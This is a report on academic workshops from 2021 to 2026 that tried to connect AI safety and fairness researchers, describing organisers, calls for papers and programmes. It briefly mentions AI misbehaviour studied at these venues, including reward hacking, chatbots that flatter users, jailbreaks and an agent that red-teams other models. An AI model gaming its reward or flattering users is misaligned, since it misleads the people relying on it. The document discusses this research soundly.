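# Workshops on Responsible Language Models and Sociotechnical AI Safety, 2022–2025

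## What were these workshops, and which researchers did they bring together?

Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) was a series of three one-day academic workshops, held from 2023 to 2025, on the harms and risks of language models. These models learn to predict text, and developers can then tune them to answer questions, follow instructions or act as agents. Dialogue between research communities was one of the organisers' two stated goals for the second workshop, in December 2024. *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024), the workshop's page on the website of its host conference, NeurIPS, gives the examples of dialogue between technical and policy researchers and between the AI safety and FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics) communities.

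AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, and its community formed around the risks of highly capable systems. FATE researchers study the harms that computing systems do to people and groups. Although the two fields have similar concerns, they ask different questions and tend to publish in different places. Between 2022 and 2025, a handful of workshops tried to bring them together. SoLaR is the main example, but a two-day workshop at Stanford in November 2023 produced the fullest written record of discussion between the two groups.

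### How a conference workshop works

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences and treat a reviewed conference paper as equal to a journal article. NeurIPS, where SoLaR met in 2023 and 2024, is one of the large machine learning conferences, along with ICML and ICLR. The Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), where SoLaR met in 2025, is newer and focuses on language models. It drew over a thousand researchers that year, according to CNTR's *Imagining Dystopias* (2025), a set of reflections from a research centre at Brown University. Each of these conferences sets aside a day or two for workshops, which researchers propose and run.

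Workshop organisers start by submitting a proposal. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2023*, Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues (2023) asked for three pages on the topic, speakers and likely audience, and two more on the organisers. Reviewers assess each proposal in writing, and the workshop chairs then choose the final list by discussion rather than simply adding up scores. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2025* (Gomez Rodriguez, Fung and Papamarkou, 2025) kept nearly all of this. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops*, Salim, Han and colleagues (2024) reported that they accepted 56 of 204 proposals and turned away strong proposals about language models because there were so many.

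Lin and colleagues complained that many workshop proposals were too broad and said they would prefer more focused ones. This put a workshop for both bias researchers and alignment researchers at a disadvantage, because it has to be broad. Other criteria favoured it, since the chairs also wanted diverse viewpoints and some form of community building. Such a workshop fit COLM's criteria more easily. In the *Call for Workshops* (2025), COLM's chairs put new communities and connections first among their purposes, and preferred emerging areas to topics that the main conference already covered well.

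Organisers who succeed then publish a call for papers, and the review that follows is light. SoLaR's *Call for Papers* (2024) limited papers to five pages, specified at least two reviewers for each, and left 25 days between the deadline and the decisions. Review at a full conference takes much longer. FAccT, the main FATE conference, allows 14 pages for its 2027 meeting and spends nearly five months on review, including a round of revision.

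A workshop day lasts seven to nine hours. The programme in NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2023) is a representative example. Six invited speakers had forty minutes each, four hours in total, and three submitted papers got five minutes each. There was also an hour-long panel and ninety minutes of posters, when authors discussed their work with attendees. Deborah Raji spoke about evaluating real-world harms, and some hours later Andy Zou spoke about "universal jailbreaks" (jailbreaks are prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Attendees could hear both talks, but their time to respond was mostly the panel and the posters. Lin and colleagues had warned organisers that long lists of invited talks leave too little time for discussion.

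Organisers are not allowed to give talks at their own workshop, so they influence it through whom they invite and what they accept. Money limits whom they can invite. NeurIPS (2024) paid no travel costs for organisers or speakers, and COLM offered workshops no funding beyond some free registrations. A lawyer or community advocate would probably need a sponsor to attend, whereas a machine learning researcher may well be going to the conference anyway.

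SoLaR was also non-archival: the organisers reviewed papers and posted them online but published no formal proceedings. This makes it easier for outsiders such as legal scholars and social scientists to take part, because they often need to publish the finished work in a journal or law review, and an archival conference paper can rule that out. FAccT offers a non-archival option for the same reason. Authors can also present unfinished work and revise it after hearing objections.

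The drawback is that a workshop paper does not count as a formal publication and is easily left out of the record. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how separate the two communities are using papers from the published proceedings of twelve conferences. It would not have counted a paper that a FATE researcher and a safety researcher wrote together but presented only at SoLaR.

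FATE's main conference grew out of *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, a 2014 NeurIPS workshop on machine learning's role in decisions about jobs, health care and policing. The workshop series ran for over four years and led to FAT* (2018), a conference at New York University's law school with an expected attendance of more than 450. The conference is now called FAccT, and FAccT (2026) received 985 full papers. Few workshops become conferences, though. The fairness workshop gathered people with a common interest who lacked a venue, whereas SoLaR's organisers were trying to join two groups that already had their own venues.

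### The two communities

FATE researchers usually begin with the people a system affects. They ask who is refused, who did the labelling work and on what terms, and who is accountable when something goes wrong. FAccT's organisers give credit, insurance, healthcare, parole, social security and immigration as examples of the decisions they have in mind. The other regular venue is AIES, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, which began in 2018 with 57 papers, according to the programme chairs of AIES (2025). Computer scientists share both venues with lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, and their methods include audits of working systems, experiments on how people use them, interviews, participatory design, legal analysis and philosophical argument.

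Safety researchers more often begin with the system. Will it do what its developers intended, and will it go on doing so once it is more capable than the people checking it? Roytburg and Miller trace the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the danger that a superintelligent machine could escape human control. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper of 2016, turned that worry into five engineering problems:

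- avoiding harmful side effects;
- preventing reward hacking, where a system scores well on its objective without doing what the designers wanted;
- supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check;
- letting a system explore safely while it learns;
- keeping it reliable when conditions differ from those of its training.

Typical methods are benchmarks, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) and interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings.

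Much of the technical work appears at machine learning conferences, but much of the discussion happens on the forum LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. Summarising Shazeda Ahmed's study of the community, Valenzuela and Harding (2024) report in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* that the Alignment Forum's moderators admit only contributors they judge to be experts, and that the forum serves as a stand-in for a journal. The field also holds its own meetings. The nonprofit FAR AI hosted one in New Orleans that ended five days before the first SoLaR and had 149 participants, according to Tan (2024) in *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*.

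Both communities use the word "alignment", which means making an AI system's behaviour fit intended goals or values. Safety researchers tend to treat it as a problem of control, of how to get the system to pursue the goal, while FATE researchers are more likely to ask whose goal it is. Roytburg and Miller think two arguments keep the groups apart. FATE researchers object that talk of future catastrophe draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI systems are hurting now. Safety researchers, and engineers generally, object that a demand for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too vague to build into a model.

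The first objection depends on a factual claim, that concern for one kind of harm reduces concern for the other, which a day of talks is unlikely to settle. A workshop is better suited to addressing the second, because the person who would have to implement a recommendation can tell the person who wrote it if it is too vague.

These are generalizations, and participants at Stanford themselves pointed out that neither community is uniform. Safety researchers disagree about which areas deserve attention and what their key concepts mean. At COLM in 2025, Nicholas Carlini, of the AI company Anthropic, sorted AI's harms into those already here, such as models that flatter their users, those about to arrive, and the existential risks that some expect soon after. CNTR's researchers noted that he mapped different camps within safety research. The FATE community is also open to some safety work. FAccT's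 chairs list "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety" among their topics for 2027, though they rule out work on "purely hypothetical concerns". A study of how people come to over-trust today's chatbots would fit, but a purely theoretical paper about a future superintelligence probably would not.

Some researchers work on both safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers by whether they used safety keywords, ethics keywords or both, and then sorted the authors by their papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% were mixed, 27% purely safety and 22% purely ethics. That surely overstates the overlap, since one stray keyword is enough to make an author mixed. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed, so a fair number of researchers have touched both subjects, but seldom in the same paper.

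### What "sociotechnical" means

Sociotechnical research studies a system together with the people, institutions and incentives around it, because studying the model alone can give the wrong answer.

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, employs recruiters who search a database of over 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. In 2023 it added a model that shows them a ranked list of 100 candidates first, which they can use or ignore. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, followed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. (Kaya works for the company.) Their measure was a ratio:

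$$\frac{P(\text{selected} \mid \text{woman})}{P(\text{selected} \mid \text{man})}$$

A value of 1 means that women and men in the database had the same chance of selection, and a value below 1 means that women had a smaller chance.

For vacancies where recruiters looked at the model's list, the ratio would have been 0.710 if they had contacted only its top candidates. The people they contacted, from the list and from their own searches afterwards, gave 0.854. Where recruiters skipped the list and searched by hand, the ratio was 0.813. Nobody retrained the model during the study. An auditor who tested it in isolation would have found a marked bias against women and could not have predicted that the recruiters who consulted it would end up with the most balanced lists.

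There are two reasons for caution. Recruiters chose when to consult the list, so the vacancies in the two groups may differ. The comparison also included everyone with a CV online, whatever their trade, so part of the gap may reflect which jobs were available.

Having a human in the loop does not necessarily remove bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose three of five candidates for interview, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with even-handed ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one racial group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Perhaps the Danish recruiters did better because they were professionals with their own search engine, while the participants had four minutes and five CVs. The studies also concern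 different biases, gender in one and race in the other, so we cannot tell which difference mattered. Either way, the harm depends on both the model and how people use it, so researchers have to study both.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who co-organised the Stanford workshop, wanted the same approach for AI safety. Valenzuela and Harding report his view that a goal like "safety" needs deep technical work and an equally robust understanding of incentives and power. SoLaR's organisers used "sociotechnical" a little differently. Their "sociotechnical track", which had its own reviewers, was for philosophy, law, policy and other work outside typical machine learning research. As a rough guide, they told authors that a paper suitable for FAccT or AIES would suit the track. By that usage, a purely conceptual essay counts as sociotechnical even if it examines no particular system.

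### Which meetings count

This section judges workshops by whether their call for papers, programme or stated purpose invited both research on social harms and research on alignment or safety. Titles are a poor guide because many workshops in these years used "responsible", "safe" or "trustworthy". SoLaR clearly meets the criterion because its organisers listed both "bias and exclusion" and "safety, robustness, and alignment" as topics. The Stanford workshop meets it because its hosts aimed to put safety researchers in conversation with FATE researchers. The New Orleans alignment workshop does not, because its topics (oversight, interpretability, robustness, generalisation and governance) all came from the safety side. The criterion is generous, since a workshop can meet it even if researchers from only one side took part.

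The main meetings, preceded by three forerunners on responsible machine learning in general, were:

- 24 July 2021: ICML's *Workshop on Socially Responsible Machine Learning*
- 29 April 2022: ICLR's *Socially Responsible Machine Learning*
- 2022: Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning, or TSRML (2022), at NeurIPS
- 16–17 November 2023: Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*
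- 16 December 2023: the first SoLaR, at NeurIPS
- 2024: MINT Lab's *What is Sociotechnical AI Safety?*, a session at FAccT
- 14 December 2024: the second SoLaR, at NeurIPS
- 10 October 2025: the third SoLaR, or SoLaR (2025), at COLM
- 2025: Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models, or ResponsibleFM (2025), at NeurIPS in Mexico City

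## How did workshops on responsible machine learning change as language models spread?

The three forerunners of 2021 and 2022 dealt mainly with classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as loan applicants likely or unlikely to repay. By the end of 2025, organisers who used much the same vocabulary of responsibility and trust wanted papers on jailbreaks, copyright and cultural awareness, and some of their contributors were studying agents. Fairness and safety researchers had come to study the same chatbots, though not always at the same workshops.

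Which workshops invited both depends a good deal on how one counts robustness, a model's ability to keep working when its inputs are unusual or someone has tampered with them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* included robustness, but security researchers were studying it for their own reasons, and almost every workshop on responsible machine learning invited work on it. If robustness alone counted as safety research, nearly all of these workshops would qualify, so it is more informative to count it only where the organisers connected it with safety or alignment.

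### Classifiers and the first foundation models

Ten researchers organised the *Workshop on Socially Responsible Machine Learning* in July 2021. In the description ICML published, they named three ways models do harm: discriminating against marginalised groups, being vulnerable to attacks that fool them or extract private data, and making predictions that are hard to justify. They complained that most researchers studied these problems separately, and invited people working on fairness, ethics, security and privacy. They did not mention alignment. Jun Zhu spoke about adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs that an attacker has subtly altered), Olga Russakovsky about bias in image recognition systems, and Kai-Wei Chang about social bias in the text that models generate.

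Nine months later, the organisers added foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets and then adapt to many tasks, to the call for the ICLR workshop. Their examples in ICLR (2022) were BERT and GPT-3. They also added a fourth kind of harm, from models that become unreliable when conditions change. The 28 accepted papers did not yet reflect this focus on foundation models. One of the two best-paper awards went to a benchmark of damaged 3D scans, and the other to a method for training a fair model on data that stays spread across many devices. Papers on language models could still involve classification. Aaron Chan and colleagues, for instance, trained a system to highlight the words that most influenced a language model's prediction, and tested it on five text classification datasets.

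Classifiers let researchers state a fairness question exactly. Yiqiao Liao and Parinaz Naghizadeh, whose abstract is in the workshop listing from ICLR, asked what happens when the training data contain old prejudices. Write $\hat{Y}=1$ if the classifier accepts a person, $Y=1$ if that person is really qualified, and $A$ for the person's group. Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

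Equalised odds requires equal rates among equally qualified people, for $y=0$ and $y=1$:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=1)$$

Liao and Naghizadeh studied models trained on records in which earlier decision-makers had wrongly marked some qualified members of a disadvantaged group as unqualified. They showed that a model trained to satisfy demographic parity on these records still satisfies it when judged by people's true qualifications, but that this does not hold for equalised odds. Demographic parity concerns only the decisions, whereas equalised odds compares people with the same qualification status, which is sometimes wrong in the records.

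Neither formula is easy to apply to a chatbot. A long answer about euthanasia is not an acceptance or a rejection, and people do not agree on a correct answer to compare it with.

Much the same people ran all three of these early workshops, with 17 people filling 28 organising places. Six of the ten ICML organisers were also among the twelve at ICLR. Five of the six organisers of the December 2022 NeurIPS workshop, Zhang, Li and colleagues' *Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning*, had helped run the ICLR workshop. Chaowei Xiao, Anima Anandkumar and Bo Li worked on all three.

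### Was the 2022 workshop a "first attempt"?

TSRML (2022) describes its workshop as "the first attempt towards bridging the gap" between the security, privacy, fairness, ethics, game theory and machine learning communities. This is hard to accept because the organisers had already held two workshops with the same aim, inviting the same communities, apart from game theory, in almost the same words. Their diversity statement also mentions organisers who were new to "this workshop series".

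Game theory was the only new name on the list, though researchers had already been working on the subject. At ICLR that April, Kun Jin and colleagues had modelled people who try to game a classifier as players in a Stackelberg game, where one side commits to a rule and the other responds. They asked how to reward applicants for improving their skills rather than for looking better on paper.

Victoria Krakovna co-organised a workshop on safe machine learning at ICLR in 2019, three years before TSRML. One of its main goals was to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. According to *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019), the organisers put fairness in the same category as reward hacking because in both cases it is difficult to specify what a system should do. About 100 people attended. The workshop would pass the test for inclusion.

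Judging by its accepted papers, the workshop's invitation achieved little. Of the 35 papers, 14 were about adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), five were about long-term safety or value alignment, and two were about fairness. Papers on adversarial examples had also made up half of the near-term submissions. Panellists noted that a system that games its reward is in effect finding adversarial examples for its own reward function, so work on robustness might help with alignment. But there was also a caution that near-term and long-term problems can look alike and still need different solutions.

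Two further meetings took place in the months before TSRML. The first, a workshop at the AAAI conference in February and March 2022, aimed to bring together "multiple perspectives". In *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022) warned participants that this made any paper easy to criticise harshly. Its proceedings, listed in dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2022* (2022), open with a session on bias and fairness. In July, IJCAI-ECAI's *AISafety 2022* (2022) raised the question of how ethics, transparency and accountability contribute to a system's safety.

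The claim might hold in a weaker form, since the organisers also argued that social responsibility was not the central theme of NeurIPS workshops on adversarial attacks. Their workshop did have a broader purpose, but other researchers seem to have seen it mainly as a security workshop. The *Related Workshops* list for BANDS, a 2023 ICLR workshop, includes it alongside seven earlier ones, all on security or adversarial attacks.

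TSRML met on 9 December 2022, nine days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The workshop's call set a submission deadline of 5 October, so none of the papers could have been written in response to ChatGPT. TSRML's *Schedule* (2022) shows a programme in transition. Four of the six contributed talks were about attacks, robustness or checks on training across many devices. Another was about tuning foundation models without exposing private data, and the last was about a system that explains a machine learning model to its users in conversation. The organisers hoped to reduce "unintended behaviors of sophisticated ML models", which is close to describing alignment, but they did not name alignment researchers among the communities they wanted to connect.

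### The safety workshop at the same conference

Alignment researchers had their own workshop at NeurIPS that year. Dan Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini organised the Workshop on Machine Learning Safety, and their description in NeurIPS's *Workshops* lists four topics: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Robustness and monitoring (detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour) would also have suited TSRML. Alignment meant building models that "represent and safely optimize" hard-to-specify human values. Systemic safety covered the use of machine learning against wider risks, such as cyberattacks or poor decisions by public servants. The topics did not include fairness, discrimination or privacy.

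*NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022), the announcement on LessWrong, described the workshop as the first, to the organisers' knowledge, at a top machine learning conference to emphasise and explicitly discuss existential risks. That claim is narrower than TSRML's and holds up better, because although Krakovna's 2019 workshop had covered long-term safety, she did not mention existential risk in her report on it. The organisers offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for authors who explained how their work related to existential risk and engaged with existing arguments.

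A researcher with a new defence against adversarial attacks could have submitted it to either the ICLR workshop that spring or the safety workshop, changing little except the introduction. Reviewers at the ICLR workshop judged papers partly on their "societal impacts", while the safety workshop offered authors prize money for relating the same sort of work to human extinction.

TSRML and the safety workshop were less divided in their organisers and speakers than in their calls for papers. Dawn Song had helped to organise both of the earlier workshops on socially responsible machine learning. Bo Li, who was running TSRML, sat on the safety workshop's panel (SlidesLive, *Panel Discussion*, 2022), as did Dorsa Sadigh, who also spoke and sat on a panel at TSRML. But all three were technical researchers. The same NeurIPS list includes *Cultures of AI and AI for Culture*, where Alex Hanna, Nick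 Seaver and three others arranged panels on how AI and culture affect each other. It shared no organisers with TSRML or the safety workshop. The wider gap at NeurIPS in 2022 may have been between people who build and test models and people who study society.

### Chatbots and whose values they follow

A year later, chatbots were part of the reason for holding a workshop. The call for NeurIPS's *AI Meets Moral Philosophy and Moral Psychology* (2023) listed advice from a chatbot as its first example of a decision in which AI systems have to weigh values. Sydney Levine, Liwei Jiang, Jared Moore, Zhijing Jin and Yejin Choi organised the workshop, held on 15 December, the day before the first SoLaR.

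Workshop organizers asked authors "to which values are we to align?" and whether current practice was "amplifying monolithic voices". They also wanted alternatives to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a second model on people's comparisons of outputs, then tunes the main model towards outputs that the second model scores highly. RLHF gave fairness and alignment researchers a reason to talk to each other, because it matters both whether the method works and who made the comparisons. Value pluralism, the idea that reasonable people hold different values and that a system should reflect more than one set of them, is relevant to both questions.

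Regina Rini's planned talk was about collecting ethical judgments from crowds, using as a framework the "decision procedure for ethics" that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951. These judgments could then serve as training data for language models. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's subject was how to find out people's preferences about who should receive a donated kidney, so that an allocation algorithm can follow them.

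The organisers also tried to address the lack of discussion at most workshops by having a junior scholar from a different field give a five-minute commentary after each invited talk. Authors could apply for these slots when they submitted a paper. But the fields were AI, philosophy and psychology, and the call didn't mention privacy, labour or environmental harm. An early speaker list included Laura Weidinger of DeepMind and Sam Bowman of New York University and Anthropic, but neither appears in the final NeurIPS programme, where all the speakers came from universities. The workshop only narrowly passes the test, because its interest in social harm was mostly about whose values a model leaves out.

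*Responsible Language Models*, held at AAAI in Vancouver on 26 February 2024, was by contrast entirely about language models. ACL's *AAAI Workshop on Responsible Language Model (ReLM) 2024* lists Faiza Khan Khattak and Lu Chang as contacts. The harms in ReLM's call included discrimination, privacy leaks, misinformation, plagiarism and environmental damage. Some of the topics had hardly existed for classifiers. One was hallucination, a problem of generated text in which a model states something false as though it were true. The organisers also asked for ways to measure a model's confidence and to let it express uncertainty, which would help users notice hallucinations.

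The organizers wanted fairness specialists, healthcare providers, and media and legal experts to attend, and hoped for "safe utilization" of language models. But they didn't list alignment as a topic, and they included robustness only as a technical property, so the workshop fails on the stricter reading. A workshop devoted to language models could evidently still leave out alignment researchers.

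Other organisers combined the two subjects in a single call that year. The call for an IJCAI workshop on trustworthy AI listed studies of fairness and exclusion as well as "robustness, safety, and collective value alignment", with a particular interest in developing countries. The call for *Safe Generative AI*, held at NeurIPS in December 2024, began with harmful or biased content and went on to attacks, privacy and overconfidence. According to the workshop's description on the NeurIPS site, no workshop had focused on the topic in the past two years. That is doubtful, since SoLaR had covered safety at the same conference a year earlier. Perhaps such claims are to be expected, because organisers competing for a place have an incentive to overlook existing workshops.

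### Safety and governance workshops at ICML

Meanwhile, safety researchers were turning their attention to products that people already used. Nine researchers organised *Next Generation of AI Safety* at ICML in Vienna on 26 July 2024. In their call on the ICML website (2024), they sought to improve the "safety and alignment of state-of-the-art AI systems as they are deployed". They listed content moderation, training methods and synthetic data among the relevant techniques, and noted that developers have to trade safety against efficiency. The call did not mention prizes for analysing existential risk. Two of the organisers, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Aleksander Mądry, had spoken at the responsible machine learning workshops, Hashimoto in 2021 and Mądry twice in 2022.

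The workshop's stated purpose was safety, but its programme was broader. *Next Generation of AI Safety*, by Kivlichan, Santurkar and colleagues, lists authors including Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, who work on alignment, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study fairness and the law, and Mahzarin Banaji, a psychologist who studies implicit bias. The accepted papers therefore bring the workshop within the scope of this report.

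ICML's *Workshop on Technical AI Governance*, held on 19 July 2025, is best classed as a borderline case. Technical AI governance means technical analysis and tools that help people to govern AI, such as evaluations, safeguards and controls on access. These tools can serve more than one community, since a regulator could use the same auditing method to look for discrimination or for dangerous knowledge. The programme (Bucknall, Soder and colleagues, 2025) includes a paper whose many authors range from Rumman Chowdhury and Arvind Narayanan, better known for work on accountability and present harms, to Nicholas Carlini and Markus Anderljung, better known for work on security and frontier AI. But one such paper does not make social harm a theme of the workshop. A workshop proposal for CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, built on the technical work while stressing that AI raises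 safety, ethical and social concerns together (Feng and Pang, 2025).

A more specialised workshop at the same ICML meets the test more clearly. It was about machine unlearning, the attempt to remove particular information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Developers might want to remove information that is personal, copyrighted or dangerous. In the abstract in ICML's *Workshops*, the organisers explain that methods such as RLHF only suppress unwanted outputs, so an attacker may still be able to extract the underlying knowledge. They wanted experts in "AI safety, privacy, and policy" to work on removal that others can verify. Bo Li was again an organiser, this time with Mantas Mazeika and six others.

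A shared technical remedy such as unlearning may be the most practical way to connect people concerned with different harms. A privacy lawyer and a researcher worried about weapons need not agree on which harm matters more, because both need a guarantee that the information is gone. But this works only for harms that share a remedy. Unlearning does nothing for underpaid data workers, for example.

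Other organisers at ICML 2025 chose narrower topics. One team gathered specialists in machine learning, psychology and economics to improve the models of human feedback used in alignment, but did not mention social harms. Another wanted to connect privacy, ethics and security researchers who study how models memorise their training data, and did not mention alignment.

### Foundation models and agents in Mexico City

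*Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models* (ResponsibleFM) was held at NeurIPS in Mexico City on 30 November 2025. Its title differs from that of the 2022 workshop mainly in the last two words. None of its fourteen organisers had organised the earlier series, though Dawn Song was an adviser. ResponsibleFM listed several old topics, such as fairness, privacy and robustness, and added truthfulness, cultural awareness, watermarking (marking generated content so that people can trace it) and defences against jailbreaks. The organisers hoped to attract ethicists, policymakers and members of affected communities.

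By then, the papers chosen for oral presentation included work on agents. Shannon Zejiang Shen and colleagues argued in their title that "completion" is not "collaboration", a distinction that matters when an agent works with a person over time. Zhaorun Chen and colleagues presented an agent that red-teams other models and adapts its attacks. Other talks covered hallucination, RLHF and the need to audit hidden operations that language model users pay for.

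The workshop passes the test. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer now prominent in AI safety, spoke on "Safety and Social Impact of Frontier Foundation Models", and Aylin Caliskan, known for her research on bias in language technology, spoke on the fairness of foundation models. But the schedule had seven keynotes and no panel. Bengio spoke near the start and Caliskan after the poster session, so any exchange between them had to happen during question time or outside the sessions. Review was also very fast, with authors hearing back four days after the deadline on papers of up to nine pages, compared with 25 days at SoLaR in 2024.

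"Safety" in the call mostly meant red-teaming, jailbreaks and protective layers around a model. The organisers did not list loss of control over highly capable systems, or scalable oversight of work that people cannot check. Fairness and safety were easier to list together when safety meant preventing harmful answers from current chatbots.

The table compares the main workshops from 2021 to 2025. It leaves out SoLaR and *Evaluating Evaluations*, a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on measuring the social impact of generative AI.

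| Workshop and venue | Date | Organisers | Harms topics | Alignment or safety topics | Language models central? | Invited both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socially Responsible Machine Learning, ICML | 24 July 2021 | Xiao, Anandkumar, Song, B. Li and six others | Bias, privacy, opacity | None beyond robustness | No | No |
| Socially Responsible Machine Learning, ICLR | 29 April 2022 | Xiao, Anandkumar, Song, B. Li and eight others | Bias, privacy, opacity, social impact | None beyond robustness | No, but in the call | No |
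| Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning, NeurIPS (TSRML) | 9 December 2022 | H. Zhang, L. Li, Xiao, Kolter, Anandkumar, B. Li | Discrimination, privacy, opacity, misuse | "Unintended behaviors", in passing | No | No |
| Machine Learning Safety, NeurIPS | December 2022 | Hendrycks, Krakovna, Song, Steinhardt, Carlini | Misuse and cyberattacks, but not fairness | Alignment, monitoring, existential risk | No | No |
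| AI Meets Moral Philosophy and Moral Psychology, NeurIPS | 15 December 2023 | Levine, Jiang, Moore, Jin, Choi | Missing values and voices | Value alignment, RLHF | Partly | Yes, narrowly |
| Responsible Language Models, AAAI (ReLM) | 26 February 2024 | Contacts: Khattak, Chang | Bias, privacy, misinformation, copyright, environment | None beyond robustness | Yes | No |
| Next Generation of AI Safety, ICML | 26 July 2024 | Kivlichan, Santurkar and seven others | Content moderation; fairness researchers among the authors | Safety and alignment of deployed systems | Largely | Yes, judging by the programme |
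| Technical AI Governance, ICML | 19 July 2025 | Bucknall, Soder and six others | Accountability researchers among the authors | Evaluations, safeguards, access controls | Partly | Borderline |
| Machine unlearning, ICML | July 2025 | Patil, Mazeika, B. Li and five others | Privacy, copyright | Removing harmful knowledge | With other generative models | Yes, on one technique |
| Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models, NeurIPS (ResponsibleFM) | 30 November 2025 | C. Chen, Huang and twelve others | Fairness, privacy, culture, copyright | Red-teaming, jailbreaks, safety layers | Yes, with multimodal models | Yes |

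None of these workshops invited both communities before 2023, but from December 2023 most did, at least in part. Chatbots probably explain much of the change, because they gave the two communities something in common to study. The table is not enough to prove this, because the organisers had also changed and conference chairs were choosing among far more proposals about language models.

### Which workshops continued in 2026

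The technical governance workshop became a series. In *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, Soder and Wei argued that the field still lacked a regular venue, and ICML hosted the second edition in Seoul in July 2026. Six of the papers came from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) covers questions including how delay could leave states unable to govern AI, whether developers could evade controls on computing power by spreading training across many sites, and how AI research might be restricted. These questions about controlling the most powerful systems would have been unusual at a FATE conference.

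The organisers of *Trustworthy AI for Good* (2026), a new workshop at the same ICML, wanted to bring together the communities for AI safety, AI for social good, and AI policy. It involved several people from earlier workshops. Zhijing Jin had co-organised the moral philosophy workshop in 2023, Rada Mihalcea and Joan Nwatu had spoken in Mexico City, and Milind Tambe had spoken at TSRML. Bengio was again a speaker, by video. Topics ranged from alignment and red-teaming to disinformation and how governments buy and oversee AI. The workshop had 237 reviewers.

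This aim differs from SoLaR's. Researchers on AI for social good often build systems to help people and then measure the benefit, whereas FATE researchers concentrate on harm and accountability. The organisers did invite work on accountability and on harm to whole populations, so the workshop qualifies for this report. The Cooperative AI Foundation also funded a prize and travel support for papers on cooperation among AI systems and between AI systems and people.

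Agents got their own workshop series, *Agents in the Wild*. The first workshop took place at ICLR in 2026 and drew 235 submissions, according to the call for the second, which ICML (2026) hosted that summer. ICLR's *Agents in the Wild* explains that agents act autonomously and make irreversible decisions in the real world, which creates dangers that ordinary safety testing does not cover. The organisers called it the "first dedicated venue" for the safety, security and trustworthiness of such agents. Their description does not mention bias or exclusion. An agent that screens job applicants could discriminate just as the classifiers of 2021 did, but the description covers such an agent's security more clearly than its fairness.

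## Who organised the SoLaR workshops, and how were they run?

Teams of twelve researchers organised the first SoLaR workshop in 2023 and the second in 2024, with six people on both teams. Most of the six worked on AI safety, while the specialists in language and its social effects changed from one year to the next. The rules for papers hardly changed. In 2025 the workshop moved from NeurIPS to COLM, a much smaller conference devoted to language models.

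### The organisers

The 2023 team listed by NeurIPS leaned towards safety. David Krueger was an alignment researcher at the University of Cambridge, and Usman Anwar was his doctoral student. Samuel Bowman, of New York University and Anthropic, worked on evaluating language models and on supervising models that may outperform the people checking them. Alan Chan, a doctoral student at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, studied the governance of AI systems. Yawen Duan and Cynthia Chen also worked on safety. Jakob Foerster of Oxford and Roberta Raileanu of Meta had backgrounds in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Laura Ruis and Robert Kirk of University College London and Kawin Ethayarajh of Stanford were doctoral students who studied the training and evaluation of language models.

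Su Lin Blodgett of Microsoft Research was the organiser closest to FATE. She was lead author on *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, which lists faults in the datasets that researchers use to measure bias. SoLaR's later calls for papers cite it as an example of the work on bias that the organisers wanted.

Blodgett, Bowman, Foerster, Raileanu, Ruis and Ethayarajh had left the organising team by 2024. NeurIPS lists six new organisers, mostly from natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University studied social bias and toxic language. Yejin Choi of the University of Washington and her doctoral student Liwei Jiang worked on moral judgment in language models and had helped organise the 2023 moral philosophy workshop. The others were Valentina Pyatkin of the Allen Institute for AI; Abulhair Saparov, who studied reasoning in language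 models; and Kayo Yin, a doctoral student at Berkeley.

The team therefore lost its reinforcement learning specialists and a researcher who had criticised how bias is measured, and gained people who worked on values. Four of the newcomers (Choi, Sap, Jiang and Pyatkin) co-authored a paper on safety moderation at that year's workshop. They seem to have joined as a group of collaborators rather than as representatives of separate fields. Both teams were almost all computer scientists, although they were trying to attract philosophers, lawyers and policy researchers.

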